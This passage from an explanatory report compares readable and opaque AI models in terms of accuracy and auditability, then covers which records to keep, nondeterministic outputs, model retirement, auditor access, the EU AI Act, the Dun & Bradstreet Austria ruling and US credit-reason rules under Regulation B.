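Readable models are most clearly less accurate on free text. The meaning of a sentence usually determines the answer, so noise does little to narrow the gap between readable models and others, and people can express the same thing in too many ways for a short list of patterns to cover. A language model can put some of its knowledge of words into readable rules, as CLIPPER's does, but RuleChef's poor results on people and organisations suggest that other judgements can't be reduced to a pattern.

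Opaque models can also help when there are too few examples to estimate a rule's confidence reliably. A model that has prior information about what the columns mean, or was trained on many other tables, doesn't depend on those examples alone. CLIPPER's advantage over an ordinary rule learner was likewise largest with little data and disappeared as the tables grew.

Unfamiliar relations are also a problem for rule learners. If "impose curfew" has never appeared in a graph, a rule learner has no examples to count, while a language model can at least interpret the name. The evidence for this advantage is indirect, because Ahrabian and colleagues' shuffling experiment suggests that some models use the names' meanings but didn't test new relations.

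Language models have no such advantage on tables of unnamed numbers or on events that mostly repeat, where classical methods and simple counting did better in the tests described earlier. On noisy tables with many rows and meaningful columns, such as FICO's, even the best opaque model may be only slightly more accurate than a readable one.

An organisation can find out whether a readable model would be less accurate by trying several methods on its own data. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) gives the rule of thumb that if many different algorithms score about the same, a simple and accurate model probably exists. Rudin has proposed that anyone who introduces an opaque model for high-stakes decisions should have to report how accurate the readable alternatives were. If a bank's opaque model classified 74% of applicants correctly and a seven-leaf tree classified 72% correctly, the opaque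 model would make 200 more correct decisions per 10,000 applicants, and the bank would have to justify using it by that gain.

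## Records, access and legal duties in an audit

A complaint is usually about a single prediction and may arrive a year after it was made. By then, someone may have corrected the data, rewritten the prompt or switched to a newer model. An auditor can still examine the prediction only if the organisation saved enough records and the auditor is allowed to inspect enough of the system. The law sets minimum requirements for some systems, but they fall well short of a complete record.

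### What to store

The table shows the records an organisation could keep for the earlier query (Norland, sign agreement, ?, 20 June) if a language model answers it directly, and if a symbolic reasoner does. All entries are invented.

| Item | Direct model prediction | Rule-based prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The query, sent on 19 June at 09:14 | The same |
| Retrieved evidence | Visit from Sudmark, 12 June; criticism of Ostia, 15 June | The same, with the visit marked as the match |
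| Prompt | Full text, version 6 | None |
| Model or program | Vendor's name and exact model version | Reasoner, version 2.3 |
| Settings | Temperature 0, seed 7 | Thirty-day window |
| Rules | None | Rule set 14, rule 208 (visit, then agreement; right in 30 of 40 cases) |
| Raw output | "Sudmark" (0.52; Ostia 0.41) | Sudmark, 0.75 |
| Human changes | None | None |

The evidence has to be a copy of the facts as they stood that day, because a clerk might later correct the entry for 12 June. The raw output should be the text before any software tidies it. If the model replied "Sudmark, or possibly Ostia" and a program kept only the first name, the tidied version would hide the uncertainty. Human changes matter because an analyst may have overruled the system, in which case the published forecast isn't the system's.

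A model's name is not enough to identify it. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) notes that the same open model can perform differently at different hosting companies. Hosts may, for example, use different prompt templates or store the parameters with fewer bits. The record should therefore include the host and, if the host discloses it, the number format.

The two records give quite different answers to the four audit questions.

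| Question | Direct model record | Rule-based record |
|---|---|---|
| Which evidence did the system use? | Partly: it shows what the model received | Yes: the visit of 12 June |
| What rule did it apply? | No | Yes: rule 208 |
| Would it give the same answer again? | Only a rerun can show this, if the model is still available | Yes, and a rerun can confirm it |
| Can someone correct an error at its source? | Only errors in the facts or the prompt | Yes, in the facts or the rule |

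The answer would still be "No" even with the model's written reasoning saved, because that text may not describe how the model chose Sudmark. The rule-based answers also depend on saving the rules, because relearning them might produce a slightly different set.

### Why the same prompt can give another answer

Language models usually choose each token partly at random. The temperature setting controls how random the choice is, and at zero the software always takes the most probable token. In practice, the same input can still produce different outputs at zero, although in theory it should not.

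The underlying cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add them can change the total. Many models use a 16-bit format called BF16, which has no number between 1 and 1.0078. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is enough to round the total up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives a result that rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 to that rounds down to 1 again.

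A program running alone on one machine normally adds numbers in the same order every time. A commercial server processes many customers' requests together in batches. According to a 2025 analysis from Thinking Machines Lab, which *The Token Not Taken* (2026) summarises, the server's software may split up its sums differently when the batch size changes. The same prompt can therefore get slightly different probabilities at busy and quiet times.

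Variation between runs matters when two tokens are nearly tied. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, so the model chose it instead and the two texts diverged from there.

Yuan and colleagues ran four small open models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. On AIME'24, a mathematics competition with only 30 questions, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 combinations, which is fewer than three questions. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard deviation was 1.04 points.

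Accuracy can understate how many answers have changed, because an answer that changes from right to wrong can cancel out one that changes from wrong to right. This matters in an audit because a person who complains cares about only one of those answers.

Small differences have more chances to change the answer when the reasoning is long. The study's two non-reasoning models varied by less than two points on AIME'24, and a one-word forecast should be even more stable. If Ostia has a probability of 0.5 and Sudmark 0.4, the answer probably won't change, but at 0.46 and 0.45 it may depend on other traffic on the server. An auditor can recognise such a case if the record includes the probabilities. If the vendor hides them, the organisation can send the prompt ten times and save all the replies.

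There is less evidence about commercial models. The paper on weight exfiltration reports thousands of completions from OpenAI's models with fixed seeds. The few differences between completions were concentrated at a small number of positions in the text.

An organisation that runs its own model can largely avoid the problem. When Yuan and colleagues used 32-bit arithmetic, the variation on AIME'24 fell to practically zero for all four models. They also built LayerCast, which stores the parameters in 16 bits to save memory but calculates in 32. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes two other solutions. One makes the software add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, which slows the server. The other, LLM-42, checks the output of requests that need to be repeatable and redoes any part that fails. The paper calls exact repeatability a "tractable engineering problem",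 which seems right, but a customer of a hosted model has to wait for the vendor to solve it.

### When the vendor retires a model

Outside auditors can't rerun a test on a model the vendor has withdrawn, even if the model's arithmetic is repeatable. Claude 1.0 was one of the two models in the first planted-hint tests, and outsiders can't repeat those tests on it because Anthropic retired it in 2024. Anthropic has since promised to preserve the parameters of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, but that doesn't give auditors access to them.

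Once a vendor retires a model, an auditor can no longer confirm the original answer or run tests that need new queries, such as deleting a fact, planting a hint or estimating Shapley values. The auditor has only one input and one output, and the vendor's next model may treat the same facts differently. When a vendor announces a retirement date, an organisation should therefore rerun a sample of its stored prompts with individual facts removed, starting with any disputed cases, and save the results.

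An organisation that uses an open model can keep the parameters and the software, though it may also need similar GPUs to get identical output. A rule-based system is much easier to preserve, since an ordinary computer will usually still run the program in ten years.

Vendors can also change a model without retiring it. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) cites a method that compares outputs to detect whether a provider has switched to a cheaper or less precise version. A customer could try something similar by sending the same hundred prompts every week. It would first have to measure how much the answers vary when nothing has changed, or it could mistake ordinary rounding differences for a change of model.

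### How much of the system an auditor can see

Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues describe the main levels of access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). With black-box access, an auditor can only send queries and read the outputs. White-box access adds the model's weights and activations. "Outside-the-box" access covers training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results. Casper and colleagues found that recent audits of leading models had relied mainly on queries, and argued that the other levels allow much closer scrutiny.

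For the Norland forecast, an auditor could use queries to establish that removing the visit changes the answer. With access to the weights, the auditor could also look for neurons that respond to visits, switch them off and see what happens, while controlling the batch size.

With access to the training data, an auditor could determine whether the model had already read about the agreement it was supposed to forecast, which is hard to establish any other way. Garnelo and Czarnecki had to infer from Claude's answers that it had probably memorised four tables. With the training data, they could have searched for those tables. Documentation can reveal faults the developer already knows about, so the auditor doesn't have to rediscover them.

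This access may not produce a readable rule. A symbolic reasoner already has one, but an auditor would still want documentation of where its facts came from.

Since 2024, queries to the leading commercial models have become less informative in some ways. The Claude and GPT-5 families don't provide token probabilities, and customers often see only a summary of the reasoning. Access to weights has become more useful because researchers have better tools for tracing features and comparing neurons, but outsiders can use those tools only on open models.

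Casper and colleagues suggested that developers could let auditors run white-box tests without handing over the weights. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the European Commission's AI Office can order companies to provide access to their AI systems, explain them and retain data. It can also appoint independent auditors.

According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, these powers apply only to systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or group develops both, and to systems that are part of very large online platforms. A hospital that builds its own extraction tool on another company's model would normally be supervised by a national authority, but several countries had not yet appointed one when the Forum wrote.

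### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, sets its most detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists many of these systems by use. The list includes recruitment and creditworthiness, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains, but the creditworthiness entry exempts fraud detection. A system that forecasts agreements between countries would not normally count as high-risk.

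The table lists the main duties that affect an audit. They are taken from Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which is a marked-up copy of the amended AI Act, and from the European Commission's *Article 86*. A provider develops a system or has it developed, and a deployer uses it.

| Article | Duty | Who has it | Start date for Annex III systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Make the system able to record events automatically | Provider | 2 December 2027 |
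| 13 | Make the output interpretable and supply clear, correct instructions | Provider | 2 December 2027 |
| 18 | Keep technical documentation for 10 years | Provider | 2 December 2027 |
| 19 and 26 | Keep the logs for at least six months | Provider and deployer | 2 December 2027 |
| 86 | Explain a decision to the person it affects | Deployer | 2 August 2026, but see below |

For high-risk systems in regulated products such as medical devices, the first four rows apply from 2 August 2028.

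The logging duty is much less specific than the sample record. Logs must cover events that help people identify risks and monitor the system, but Article 12 lists the required contents in detail only for remote biometric identification. It does not list the prompt, output or model version for a credit model.

The six-month minimum is also short. The Act requires companies to keep logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, but an auditor who arrives after a year may still find them gone. Banks must keep their logs under financial services law, which may require a longer period.

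It is unclear whether people can use Article 86 yet. The Omnibus didn't postpone it, so under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113* it has applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying a system as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. Even then, the Act will apply to high-risk systems already on the market only if their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

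Article 86 also applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, has published an argument that this may limit Article 86's practical effect. The article probably adds most by covering decisions a person makes based on a system's output, as well as fully automated ones.

A model's explanation of its own output would do little to meet these duties. It isn't a log of events, so it can't satisfy Article 12 by itself. A provider could describe it as a feature in the instructions, but Article 13 requires those instructions to be correct, and presenting unverified text as the cause of the output might be incorrect.

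Article 86 requires "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that an explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively. A false reason would fail that test, even if it were clear. For example, if a bank's model rejects an applicant because of a missed payment but gives low income as the reason, the explanation leads the applicant to dispute the wrong thing.

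### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people a right to information about fully automated decisions that significantly affect them, whether or not the system is high-risk. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) reports that the customer's credit score was good.

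The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled that the organisation responsible must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the customer can understand which personal data the system used and how. The Court held that providing a complex formula isn't enough, but that explaining how different data would have changed the result may be. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

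Because of the word "actually", a merely plausible reason written by the model itself shouldn't satisfy the ruling. But the ruling doesn't prohibit opaque models. A lender could rerun an application with a higher income, find that the model now approves it, and tell the applicant so. It would have to run this test while the model was still available, and repeat it if the decision was close. The result would be a true statement about the effect of one column, although the lender still wouldn't know the model's general rule. The Court didn't decide when such a statement would be enough.

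Readable rules make compliance easier only if the company selects the relevant ones, because a million rules would help a customer no more than a formula would.

### Refusing credit in the United States

US law is more specific about reasons but covers a narrower set of decisions. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application must give the applicant specific reasons or explain how to request them. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires these to be the principal reasons. Vague ones, such as failure to reach a qualifying score, are not enough. The regulation also covers business credit, with lighter requirements when the applicant is a larger firm, but it generally doesn't cover a bank's refusal to authorise a single card payment in a shop.

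The official commentary on Regulation B comes close to requiring a faithful explanation. The reasons a lender gives must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If the age of an applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender has to disclose it, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan. But the lender doesn't have to explain how a factor counted, so "length of residence" is an acceptable reason.

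For a points-based model, the commentary suggests comparing a rejected applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who just passed. If those who just passed averaged 35 points for payment history and 15 for length of employment, and the rejected applicant got 10 and 12, the shortfalls are 25 and 3, so payment history comes first in the notice.

A language model does not assign points to each column. A lender could estimate each column's influence with deletion tests or Shapley values, but the two methods may rank the columns differently. A reason written by the model would be acceptable only if it was accurate, and the lender would have to run much the same tests to check.

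The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which is responsible for Regulation B, stated in 2022 that lenders must give specific reasons even when they use complex algorithms. The Bureau can withdraw such guidance fairly easily, but the Act itself imposes the duty. In November 2025 the Bureau proposed narrowing other parts of Regulation B, mainly those on indirect discrimination, but did not propose changing the requirement to give reasons.

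Regulation B requires lenders to keep a consumer's application, and the recorded information they used to evaluate it, for 25 months after notifying the applicant of the decision. An auditor who arrives after a year should still find the file. A prompt containing the applicant's details arguably counts as information used in the evaluation, but it is less clear whether the model version does.
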